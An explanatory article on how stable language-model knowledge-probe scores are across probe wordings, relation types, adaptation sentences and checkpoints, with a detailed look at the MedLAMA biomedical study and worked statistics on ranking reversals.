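# How stable are knowledge-probe results across probe sentences, relation types and pretraining checkpoints?

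## What does a knowledge probe measure, and what can make its score vary?

A knowledge probe tests how many facts a language model can reproduce without looking anything up. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. The long first phase of this training is called pretraining. Many sentences in the training text state facts, so afterwards the model can often complete a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is". A probe turns facts from a database into sentences and checks whether the model ranks the true completion above false ones. The probe score is the share of facts for which it does. Researchers often treat this score as the amount of knowledge stored in the model. They use it to compare models and to track what one model gains or loses during training.

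Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, began this line of work with a probe called LAMA. They say a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a model "knows" a fact only if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent phrasings. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it when the prompt closely resembles the text where the fact first appeared. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, are more cautious still, taking a correct answer as evidence that a model can select a fact in a given context and inferring nothing from it about what the model believes.

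How much stability matters depends on what counts as knowing a fact. If the model only has to get the fact right in one sentence, a score from one sentence per fact is the whole measurement. But if it also has to get the fact right when the sentence is rephrased, that score is only a sample, and researchers need to measure how much scores vary between phrasings.

### From a fact to a probe sentence

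Databases store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, has capital, Kampala). The relation is the kind of link between the subject and the object, and hundreds of triples can share the same one. Triples for general knowledge usually come from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. Medical triples often come from the Unified Medical Language System, which merges more than 150 specialist vocabularies.

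To turn triples into sentences, the designer of a probe writes a template for each relation, such as "The capital of X is Y", with slots for the subject and the object. A template filled with one fact is a probe sentence. All facts of a relation usually share a template, so a clumsy one can lower the scores for all of them. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, therefore suggest looking at scores relation by relation.

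LAMA has one handwritten template for each of its 41 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,000 facts per relation. Petroni and colleagues knew that other wordings would give higher or lower scores, and argued that the score is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows, because a model that fails on one wording might succeed on another. This reasoning is fair for failures, but a model can also produce the right object by guessing or through a loose association between two names, which raises the score.

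### Filling a blank

LAMA was built around models like BERT, which Google trained to restore words hidden at random in a sentence. The probe hides the object ("The capital of France is ____"), and the model gives a probability to every token (a whole word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. LAMA then ranks about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share and checks the true object's rank.

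Petroni and colleagues required the answer to be a single token because generating several tokens requires extra settings, such as how to penalise length or repetition, which would make the measurement less clear. This rule excludes many names. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, checked the names of 194 UN member countries and found that one common version of BERT splits 32% of them into several tokens, while the RoBERTa models split 88%. "Togo" is one token in one version of BERT and two in another. Models of the GPT type, known as causal models, are also difficult to probe because they read only from left to right, so they can use the whole sentence only if the blank comes last.

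### Ranking complete statements

BEAR, the probe that Wiland and colleagues built in response, does away with the blank. It writes out one full statement for every candidate answer and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the statements. For a causal model the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is a sum over tokens:

log p(statement) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

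Each term in the sum is the log-probability of a token given the tokens before it. Models like BERT don't predict tokens from left to right, so for them BEAR hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up each token's log-probability. This lets BEAR compare answers of any length and give the same test to left-to-right models and models like BERT.

*BEAR* uses the capital of Uganda as its worked example, with four capitals as options. The last column below converts the log-likelihoods into each option's share of the four options' total probability, assuming the logarithms are natural.

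| Statement | Log-likelihood | Rank | Share among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | -6.2 | 1 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | -7.1 | 2 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | -8.4 | 3 | 7% |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | -9.8 | 4 | 2% |

Values closer to zero mean higher probability, so Kampala ranks first and the fact counts as correct. Its lead over the capital of Brunei is 0.9, which makes it about two and a half times as likely. The score doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.9 and a lead of 9 both count as one correct answer. A new wording that lowered Kampala's value by one unit relative to that of Brunei's capital would make the answer count as an error, even if the model still ranked Kampala close to the top.

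BEAR contains 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with three templates per relation so that users can see how much the wording changes the score. The score for one set of templates is the share of all facts for which the true statement ranks first. LAMA averages within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with 1,000. The two methods can therefore give different scores for the same answers.

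Blank-filling and ranking can also give different results for how a model's knowledge changes over time. Ploner and colleagues trained a BERT model further on five batches of scientific abstracts and found a much larger loss of knowledge with blank-filling than with ranking. For "The native language of Marie Curie is ____", the model's top three completions had become "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words fit the style of an abstract but reveal little about whether the model still links Curie with Polish. A ranking probe never includes such words among its answer options. Part of a blank-filling score therefore depends on whether the model predicts the right kind of answer.

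### Retrieving the nearest entity

A third method, the retrieval probe, compares vectors, which are the long lists of numbers that language models use internally to represent words or sentences. Texts that the model treats as related tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The probe computes a vector for the query and one for every candidate entity, and takes the entity with the highest cosine similarity to the query as the answer. For a query vector q and an entity vector e, cosine similarity is (q · e) / (|q| |e|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The method can handle names of several tokens because each name gets one vector.

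Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, tested LAMA's facts with fastText, an older method that needs much less compute than BERT and gives each token a fixed vector whatever the sentence around it. They matched the subject alone against the candidate objects, so the query carried no information about the relation. This method found the right object for 41.2% of facts, averaged over relations, against 39.6% for BERT with the same candidate lists. The lists helped, since each contained only objects of the relation in question, but a respectable score can evidently come from associations between names.

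Biomedical probing could benefit most from retrieval. *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MedLAMA, a probe of 19 medical relations in which only 2.6% of answers are single tokens. Its queries include the relation, as in "Elvitegravir may prevent ____", and the search covers all the entities in the set, not just those of the right type.

### Top answers and chance

Acc@1 is the share of facts for which the model's first choice is correct, and acc@10 is the share for which a correct answer is among its first ten. LAMA calls this kind of measure "precision at k". The two scores can differ widely. BERT-large ranked the right object first for 32.3% of LAMA's Wikidata facts and in the top ten for around 60%.

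Interpreting acc@1 or acc@10 requires knowing the chance level, the score of a random guesser. With n options and one right answer, chance is 1/n for acc@1 and 10/n for acc@10. BEAR's chance level is 4.7% for acc@1. Its questions with several subjects per answer have about 23 options on average, and random guessing among 23 options would score 43% on acc@10, so only acc@1 is informative for these questions. LAMA has 21,000 candidates, so random guessing scores almost zero, but always naming the relation's most common object scores about 22% because the answers are so unevenly distributed.

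Chetvergov and colleagues correct for chance with the formula (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the chance level. Their multiple-choice test, PROOF, has a chance level of 8.64%, and the correction lowers the score of the best of 18 models, Qwen3.6-27B, from 57.6% to 53.6%. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 6.58%, below chance, because it chose "I don't know" on most questions. Its score therefore reflects declining to answer at least as much as missing facts.

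### Kinds of relation

In a one-to-one relation, such as a country's capital, each subject has its own object. In a many-to-one relation, such as a country's continent, several subjects share an object. In a many-to-many relation, such as "shares a border with" or "may treat", a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects.

Relation type also affects scoring. BEAR's chance level is 1.7% on one-to-one relations, which have up to 60 options, and 5.1% on many-to-one relations. In many-to-many relations, a query can have several correct answers. Petroni and colleagues describe removing the other correct answers from the candidates before ranking, but Wiland and colleagues report that LAMA counts "Poland" as the correct answer for Germany's neighbour and marks "Denmark" wrong. BEAR leaves out many-to-many relations, and MedLAMA allows up to ten correct answers per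 query. Papers also differ in how relations are classified. Petroni and colleagues count two one-to-one relations among LAMA's 41, while a table in *BEAR* lists none.

### Checkpoints and continued pretraining

Pretraining updates a model's weights in small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save along the way. The developers released more than 500 checkpoints of the open model OLMo, one for every 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of another open model, Pythia, from step 0 to step 143,000, eleven of them in the first 512 steps.

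Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, ran the BEAR probe on each checkpoint in turn. They warn that a model may answer correctly at one stage of training and wrongly later, so they doubt that there is always a definite point at which a model has learned a fact.

Continued pretraining means training a finished model on more unlabelled text, usually from a particular field or a later date. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples of one task. Probes can also be used during continued pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tests Llama models after each repeated pass over 9,171 updated Wikipedia documents.

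### Two kinds of sampled sentence

Papers on probing often mention "randomly sampled sentences", which can mean two different things. Petroni and colleagues sampled ten Wikipedia sentences for each of a set of facts, hid the object and had the model fill it in. Those are probe sentences, because each one is used to test the model on a fact.

Meng and colleagues sampled 10,000 sentences from PubMed, the database of medical literature, to prepare the model for probing. They cut off the second half of each sentence and briefly trained the model to match beginnings with their own endings, for example "Social-distancing largely" with "reduces coronavirus infections". The training takes less than a minute on two graphics cards. They then asked the model the medical questions. The PubMed sentences are adaptation sentences, meaning that they get the model used to matching a gap with its filler. They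 were not chosen for the tested facts. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), also separates probes of unchanged models from probes of adapted ones.

Drawing new probe sentences changes the questions put to the same model, whereas drawing new adaptation sentences produces a slightly different model to test on the same questions. A small spread in scores across one kind of draw therefore doesn't show that the spread across the other is small. Adaptation and continued pretraining both update the weights on ordinary text, but only continued pretraining is meant to teach the model something from that text.

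### Three questions of stability

A knowledge probe's score might change with the sentences used for probing or adaptation, or with the type of relation tested. It might also differ at another checkpoint, whether earlier or later in pretraining or after continued pretraining.

A single score cannot show how stable a result is across probe sentences, relation types or checkpoints, because it comes from one set of sentences, one mix of relations and one checkpoint. PROOF reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 36.9% with the standard instruction and 26.5 points lower with a more concise one, on the same questions and options. It also reports that Phi-3-medium scored 45.4% overall, with 36.4 points between its best and worst subject areas.

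Two checkpoints can have the same score but answer different questions correctly. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) breaks any change in accuracy into acquisition (the share of questions that go from wrong to right) minus forgetting (the share that go from right to wrong). Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after further training gains 80 correct answers and loses 80 others. Its score is still 40%, although it now misses a fifth of the questions it used to get right.

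## How did one biomedical study test all three kinds of stability?

Meng and colleagues tested whether their medical probe gives consistent results across sentence samples, relation types and numbers of training steps. These checks resemble the three questions of stability, but two of them are narrower. The samples are drawn from the sentences used to adapt the model, so the medical questions stay the same across samples. The paper's "pre-training steps" are steps in the brief tuning on those sentences. Scores at step 50 and step 200 therefore come from slightly different versions of one finished model, not from checkpoints in its original pretraining.

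### The questions in MedLAMA

The Unified Medical Language System contains 3.6 million entities and more than 35 million triples, spread over 818 relation types. Much of this is poorly suited to a probe, because some entity names, such as "t(8;21)(q22;q22)", are hardly natural language and some questions have hundreds of correct answers. Meng and colleagues reviewed the relations by hand and dropped those with too few triples and those that mainly serve to organise the database, such as taxonomic links. They then drew 1,000 questions at random for each of the 19 remaining relations. The questions have 2.3 correct answers on average.

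Each relation has one handwritten template, for example "X might treat Y" or "The gene product X is encoded by gene Y". The study therefore can't show how much rewording a template would change the score. It also can't fully distinguish whether a high score comes from an easy relation or a good template.

Some questions contain words from their answers. One asks what "Dengue virus live antigen CYD serotype 1" may prevent, and the answer is dengue, so a model can get it right by matching words. Meng and colleagues therefore made a "hard" set for each relation by filtering out questions whose words overlap too much with the answer. They report results for both the full and hard sets.

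Existing probing methods did very badly on MedLAMA, largely because few of its answers are single tokens. Meng and colleagues tried filling several blanks in a row, having generative models write out the answer, and ranking entities by the average log-probability of their tokens. None reached 1% acc@1, and the best acc@10 was about 3%.

### How Contrastive-Probe tunes and tests a model

Meng and colleagues suspected that the models could do better if their vectors suited the task. BERT learned to restore hidden tokens, which did not require the vector of a question to lie near the vector of its answer. The group's method, Contrastive-Probe, tunes the model to place question and answer vectors close together before testing it on medical questions.

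The 10,000 adaptation sentences come from PubMed for the biomedical models and from Wikipedia for BERT. Given the first half of a sentence, the model has to pick out the right ending from all the texts in the same batch, a batch being the group of examples it processes in one step. The training minimises a loss called InfoNCE:

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xₚ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) / τ) ]

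Here xᵢ is a text in the batch, such as the beginning of a sentence, and xₚ is the other half of the same sentence. The function f turns a text into a vector. To do this, Contrastive-Probe removes the part of the model that predicts words and takes the vector of a marker that BERT-type models place at the start of every text. cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The first sum runs over i from 1 to the batch size N, and the second runs over 𝒩ᵢ, the set of beginnings and endings in the batch that xᵢ is compared with. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count, and Meng and colleagues set it to 0.03.

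At that temperature, small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. Suppose a beginning has a similarity of 0.60 to its own ending and 0.50 to a single rival. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.03 and taking the exponential gives about 28, so the true ending gets 28/29, or 97%, of the total and the contribution to the loss is 0.035. If the two similarities were equal, the true ending would get half, and the contribution would be 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore makes the two halves of a sentence more similar to each other and less similar to halves of other sentences.

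After the tuning, the probe retrieves the entities whose vectors are nearest to each medical question's vector. A good score may or may not show that the knowledge was stored before the tuning.

Meng and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that they stopped at a fixed 200 steps to compare models. Their table of settings lists step 150 for the reported results, so the exact stopping point is a little uncertain.

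### Ten sets of adaptation sentences

Meng and colleagues tuned and probed nine models ten times each, with a different random set of sentences each time. The scores below are percentages averaged over the ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | acc@1, full set | acc@10, full set | acc@1, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderBERT | 8.00 ± 0.60 | 26.41 ± 1.08 | 6.08 ± 0.52 |
| SapBERT | 7.80 ± 0.38 | 30.41 ± 1.23 | 5.15 ± 0.27 |
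| PubMedBERT | 5.71 ± 0.58 | 24.31 ± 1.29 | 4.49 ± 0.49 |
| BlueBERT | 4.87 ± 0.43 | 19.87 ± 0.62 | 4.12 ± 0.46 |
| SciBERT | 3.64 ± 0.33 | 18.11 ± 1.95 | 2.14 ± 0.30 |
| BioBERT | 3.28 ± 0.20 | 15.46 ± 0.93 | 2.14 ± 0.23 |
| UmlsBERT | 2.94 ± 0.21 | 11.64 ± 0.46 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| BERT | 1.95 ± 0.40 | 6.96 ± 0.96 | 0.67 ± 0.19 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83 ± 0.15 | 8.64 ± 0.79 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |

BERT is the only general-purpose model in the table. SapBERT and CoderBERT are versions of PubMedBERT trained further on medical knowledge. All nine models are small by current standards and date from 2021 or earlier.

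PubMedBERT answered about 1,085 of the 19,000 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 110 questions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of single runs would score between roughly 4.6% and 6.8%. The average of ten runs is more reliable, with a standard error of 0.58/√10, or 0.18 percentage points.

The standard deviation of acc@1 ranges from 5% of the score for SapBERT to 21% for BERT. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten runs. For PubMedBERT, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.40 to 1.06 points.

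### Small deviations, but "not very stable"

Meng and colleagues call the standard deviations small when discussing PubMedBERT's results. They add in a footnote that the choice of corpus is unimportant, because Wikipedia text gives similar results. Yet in their limitations they call the probe's performance "not very stable", so they average over ten runs.

Both descriptions are fair because they suit different comparisons. PubMedBERT leads BERT by 3.76 points, more than five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, so a new set of sentences would almost never reverse their order. The spread is also small compared with the improvement over older probing methods, which scored below 1%. But CoderBERT leads SapBERT by only 0.20 points, and each varies by more than that from run to run, so a single run is almost no help in determining which of the two contains more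 medical knowledge.

The standard deviations don't isolate the effect of the sentences either. Meng and colleagues attribute the variation to both the tuning corpus and the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices a program makes during training. These choices can include the order of the sentences, which determines the endings that compete in a batch. Since the seed changed along with the sentences, some of the 0.58 points could have appeared even if every run had used the same 10,000 sentences.

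Scores also appear to have changed between versions of the paper, by more than they varied across the ten runs. Meng and colleagues posted three versions between October 2021 and May 2022, and the paper still contains a second set of scores, without standard deviations, that apparently comes from the first version. The abstract gives PubMedBERT's older acc@10 of 28%, whereas the conclusion gives 24%. The older acc@1 is 7.32% for PubMedBERT, 4.54% for BioBERT and 4.65% for SapBERT.

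These older scores are too far from the ten-run averages for the draw of sentences to plausibly explain the difference. BioBERT's older score is six standard deviations above its average, and SapBERT's is eight below. SapBERT trails both PubMedBERT and BlueBERT in the older results but is well ahead of them in the newer ones. Some other part of the procedure must have changed, perhaps the number of steps or another setting. The "±" therefore greatly understates how much the scores might vary if the study were repeated.

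### How often would one run reverse a ranking?

The averages and standard deviations allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each model's scores are normally distributed around its published average, and that the runs for different models are independent. The difference between two models in a single run then has an average of μ₁ − μ₂ and a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²). The chance that the weaker model comes out ahead is

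P(reversal) = Φ( −(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The difference between SciBERT and BioBERT is 3.64 − 3.28 = 0.36, and its standard deviation is √(0.33² + 0.20²) = 0.39. Their ratio, 0.93, gives a reversal probability of about 18%. The last column below gives the chance of a reversal between two averages of ten new runs each.

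| Higher and lower acc@1 | Gap in points | Standard deviation of the gap | Reversal, one run each | Reversal, ten-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderBERT, SapBERT | 0.20 | 0.71 | 39% | 19% |
| PubMedBERT, BlueBERT | 0.84 | 0.72 | 12% | below 0.1% |
| SciBERT, BioBERT | 0.36 | 0.39 | 18% | 0.2% |
| BERT, ClinicalBERT | 0.12 | 0.43 | 39% | 19% |

Averaging over ten runs is enough to rank SciBERT against BioBERT, but not CoderBERT against SapBERT. Reducing the probability of a reversed ranking to 5% for the second pair would take about 35 runs per model. All these percentages are approximate, because they are calculated as if the published averages were the true ones, using standard deviations from only ten runs.

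The calculation would change if every model had the same ten sets of sentences. A set that suits one model may well suit another, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. If the scores have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a reversal falls from 18% to 11% for SciBERT and BioBERT, and from 39% to 35% for CoderBERT and SapBERT. A negative correlation would raise the chance. Calculating the correlation requires each model's score on each set, not just the averages and standard deviations. BERT had its own pool of sentences from Wikipedia, so it can't have shared its sets with the biomedical models.

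The choice between acc@1 and acc@10 affects the top of the ranking more. SapBERT leads CoderBERT by 4.00 points on acc@10, and by the same calculation the chance of a single run reversing their order is below 1%. So CoderBERT may be slightly better at ranking a correct answer first, but SapBERT is clearly better at getting one into the top ten. ClinicalBERT and BERT also swap places between the two measures. BERT is slightly ahead on acc@1 over the full set, although Meng and colleagues state that the biomedical models always beat it.

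On the hard set, SciBERT and BioBERT tie at 2.14%, so SciBERT's lead on the full set comes from questions that share words with their answers. CoderBERT's lead over SapBERT instead grows to 0.93 points, and the reversal probability drops to about 6%.

### Relations, tuning steps and layers

Meng and colleagues also tracked PubMedBERT's acc@1 during the tuning, for the nine relations with the best results and for the average of all 19. The curves have a similar shape whichever set of sentences the model received, but different relations peak at different steps. At any fixed step, some relations are therefore near their peak while others are before or past it, so a gap between two relations partly reflects how they respond to the tuning.

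The best number of steps also differs between models and between question sets. Meng and colleagues wanted a common validation set, a separate group of questions for choosing when to stop, but left open what a fair one would contain. Choosing each model's best step on the test questions would bias the scores upwards.

The plot leaves out the ten relations with weaker results, where stability is probably hardest to achieve. Each relation has 1,000 questions, so a score of 2% means 20 correct answers, and five more or fewer would change the score by a quarter.

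The ranking of the models also depends on the relation. BlueBERT gets its highest score on relation 12, "The disease X stems from the normal tissue Y", while PubMedBERT gets its highest on relation 3, "The gene product X is encoded by gene Y". Drawing more adaptation sentences wouldn't remove this interaction between model and relation. MedLAMA gives all 19 relations equal weight, but a hospital interested only in treatments might need a ranking based on just a few of them. Meng and colleagues speculate that the differences come from the models' training texts.

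Similarly, when the medical questions changed, PubMedBERT kept its top position but Contrastive-Probe lost its advantage over blank-filling. The new questions came from BioLAMA, a biomedical probe that Sung and colleagues released at about the same time as MedLAMA. It has 36 relations, of which only "may treat" is also in MedLAMA, and the two probes share no questions. PubMedBERT came first among the four models that Meng and colleagues tested on BioLAMA with Contrastive-Probe. For BioBERT, Contrastive-Probe had raised acc@1 on MedLAMA from 0.17%, with one version of blank-filling, to 3.28%. On BioLAMA it did worse than blank-filling for this model in all three parts of the benchmark, for example 1.04% against 3.67% on the facts from Wikidata.

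These models process text in twelve successive layers. In their last comparison, Meng and colleagues repeated the probe after removing one or more layers from the end. Accuracy stayed high without the final layer but dropped considerably without the last three.

Relations differed here too. With only its first three layers, PubMedBERT reached its best accuracy, above 15%, on relation 11, "X is associated morphology of Y". One question in this relation pairs the subject "Posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" with the answer "Traumatic arteriovenous fistula". Early layers may be enough to match such similar names, in which case the high score has little to do with medical knowledge. Meng and colleagues conclude instead that training should treat layers and relations separately when adding facts to a model. Their results support comparing relations with care, but they didn't test whether such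 training works.

### How reliable is the answer key?

All these scores depend on the database's list of correct answers. To check it, Meng and colleagues took PubMedBERT's top ten answers to 15 questions and asked a senior PhD graduate in cell biology to rate them from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a perfect answer). The database counted 13 of the 150 answers as correct. The expert gave the top rating to another 20 that the database didn't list.

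Meng and colleagues add these together and report that accuracy rises from 8.67% to 22% (33 of 150). But the expert had rated three of the database's 13 answers as only related to the question, so by the expert's judgement alone, 30 answers (20%) were perfect. The paper calls the 22% acc@10, but it is a share of answers rather than questions, so it isn't comparable with PubMedBERT's 24.31% in the main results.

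An incomplete answer list can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, as happened with the blood-pressure drug moexipril. The database lists hypertension, heart failure and two other conditions that the drug might treat. PubMedBERT's first answer was "Essential Hypertension", the most common form of high blood pressure, which the expert accepted but the database doesn't include. "Hypertension" came third, so the question counts as a failure on acc@1. If another set of adaptation sentences moved "Hypertension" to the top, it would count as a success, though both answers are medically sound. Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from switches between listed and unlisted correct answers.

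One expert and 15 questions are too few to estimate how common this is. Some of the expert's decisions are also generous. For the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, the accepted answers include both "Tuberin" and the TSC2 gene. For a rare lymphoid disorder that can follow a transplant, they include several close variants of the disorder's own name. PubMedBERT could have found such answers by matching words, so the expert's higher figure may not reflect more medical knowledge.

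### What later work took up

Later researchers have used the questions more than the tuning method. Youssef and colleagues list MedLAMA in their survey as a dataset for domain-specific knowledge. *Reliable and diverse evaluation of LLM medical knowledge mastery* (2024) uses MedLAMA's facts to test large language models, with 1,000 true and 1,000 false triples per relation. Transforming the statements lowered Llama3-8B's score by 31% and Vicuna-7B's by 66%. The form of the question clearly affected these models' scores, although they had no adaptation sentences to vary.

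*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) takes facts from the medical database itself and asks models to judge each one true or false. Performance varied strongly between semantic categories and was particularly weak on rare conditions, so uneven results across types of medical fact aren't limited to Contrastive-Probe or to BERT-type models. *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (2022) addresses instability directly. It places each BioLAMA fact in varying contexts and classifies it as understood, confused or misunderstood based on how the answers' ranks change. This distinction can't be drawn from Meng and colleagues' ten-run averages, which don't show whether a model keeps answering the same questions correctly.

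*Self-supervised Rewiring of Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (2022) uses the same tuning method, applying the InfoNCE loss to fewer than 7,000 unlabelled audio recordings. It aims for faster fine-tuning with fewer labels and doesn't probe for facts. Most speech models lack a marker whose vector stands for the whole recording, so the method averages the vectors of all the recording's parts. Causal language models such as Llama would need a similar change, because their first token's vector can't reflect any of the words that follow. No one seems to have published a repeat of the ten-run test on causal models.

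## How much does a score change with the probe sentences drawn?

A probe sentence combines a template with a fact, so a new draw can change the wording, the facts or both. Changing the wording tests whether a model still gives the same answer, while changing the facts tests how far its score would apply to other facts of the same kind. The ten draws in the biomedical study replaced only the sentences used for tuning, so the probe sentences stayed the same.

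### Paraphrases of the same question

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. Each relation has 2 to 20 templates, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y" for television series. The templates come from LAMA, an automatically built collection of paraphrases, Wikipedia sentences and the researchers themselves. Graduate students compared a sample of the new templates with LAMA's and judged 95.5% of the sample to be paraphrases.

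A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of templates for each fact. Consistency is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the same answer. Suppose a relation has four templates for a person's birthplace, and the model's answers are Paris, Paris, Paris and London. Three of the six pairs agree, so the consistency is 50%, whether or not any of the answers is correct. Elazar and colleagues excluded many-to-many relations, where two different answers can both be correct, and measured consistency on the remaining 31 relations. They also restricted the models' answers to the objects that the database lists for the relation.

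They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all released in 2018 or 2019. BERT-large got these results, averaged over relations:

| Measure | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| Facts right with LAMA's template | 48.1% |
| Template pairs with the same answer | 61.1% |
| Facts right with at least one template | 65.7% |
| Facts right with all templates | 29.5% |

About 36% of the facts were therefore right with some wordings and wrong with others. Only about three fifths of the facts that BERT-large got right with LAMA's template were also right with every paraphrase. Petroni and colleagues had argued that a score from one template is a lower bound on what a model knows. The 65.7% of facts that were right with at least one wording supports them, if one correct answer is enough to count as knowing a fact. But if a model has to be right with every wording, the 48.1% score from LAMA's template is too high.

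The last two rows of the table also depend on the number of templates. Adding a template can only raise the share of facts a model gets right at least once, and can only lower the share it gets right every time. These figures can therefore be compared between models tested on ParaRel, but not with figures from a probe that has three templates per relation.

The inconsistent answers can differ widely. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large chose Amsterdam with "was born in", Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "is a ____-born person". Even when two templates had the same main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave the same answer in 78.7% of cases.

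A model can be consistent without knowing the facts. A program that always names a relation's most common object is 100% consistent but gets 23.1% of the facts right. BERT-large wrongly attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show.

They also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it to give similar answers to paraphrases from three relations. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the ordinary word-prediction part of the training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, so higher consistency alone doesn't show that a model has improved.

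### A steady average over changing answers

In BEAR, rewording the templates had little effect on the overall score. Wiland and colleagues scored 22 models with three sets of templates, and the ± they report ranges from 0.2 to 1.3 points. The best model, Llama-2-13B, scored 66.9% ± 1.0.

Wiland and colleagues call the ± value a standard deviation in the text but a standard error in the caption of the results table. With three sets of templates, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, so if the caption is right, the standard deviation between sets is about 1.7 times the ± value. A standard deviation estimated from three values is also very rough. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 point has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 6.3 points.

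Scores on single relations could change much more. BERT-base got 63% of the facts right with "X is the capital of Y" and 65% with "X serves as the capital of Y", but only 20% with "Y has its governmental seat in X". Wiland and colleagues describe the drop as about 80%, although a fall from 63% to 20% is closer to two thirds. Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain this drop. Other models, such as Llama 2, showed no drop with this template. Wiland and colleagues suspect that BERT had seen too few styles of writing, because it learned mainly from Wikipedia.

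The overall score can stay steady because gains and losses in different relations cancel out. Suppose a new template shifts each relation's score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average over 60 relations then has a standard deviation of 8/√60, or about 1 point. BEAR's results fit this explanation. Less cancels out across its 14 one-to-one relations than across its 46 many-to-one relations, and the one-to-one average has the larger ± for 17 of the 22 models.

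A model's answers can also change between templates while its score on the relation stays the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 facts right with each of two templates. They may be the same 60 facts. At the other extreme, the second template's correct answers include all 40 facts the model got wrong with the first, so only 20 facts are right with both and the other 80 change between right and wrong. If the two sets of correct answers were independent, 36 facts would be right with both.

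For two templates with accuracies a and b, the share of facts that are right with both lies between these limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share right with both ≤ min(a, b)

The averages alone can't show where in this interval a model lies. Locating it requires the model's answers for individual facts, which a probe already produces and researchers could publish with the scores.

### Hundreds of wordings for one fact

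Three templates, or even twenty, are a small sample of the ways to state a fact. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) built MyriadLAMA, which has 100 templates for each of 41 relations. They wrote five templates per relation by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase each of them 19 times. They also varied the subjects' names with aliases from Wikidata. The templates and aliases together give about 263 prompts for each combination of subject and relation, and almost 6.5 million in all.

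To measure how much accuracy depends on the prompts drawn, they chose one prompt at random for each question, computed the accuracy and repeated this 50,000 times. They tested Llama 3 8B, a causal model from 2024, with and without four solved examples before the question. All values in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Solved examples | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Range | Best template per relation | Right with at least one prompt |
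|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Any relation | 52.1 | 2.7 | 20.3 | 73.4 | 88.7 |
| Same relation, random templates | 68.7 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 89.3 |
| Same relation, same template | 72.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

With no examples, two draws of probe sentences could easily differ by several points, and the most extreme differed by almost 29 points. With four examples in the same template, the standard deviation was about a thirteenth as large. Part of the improvement comes from the form of the answers. The questions ask for one word, but without examples the model gave just one word only 16% of the time. Examples from the same relation also show whether the answer should be, say, a country or a profession.

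The ranges are so wide partly because there were so many draws. The highest and lowest of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 8.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.7 for three draws. A range from MyriadLAMA therefore isn't comparable with the range over BEAR's three templates, but the standard deviations are comparable.

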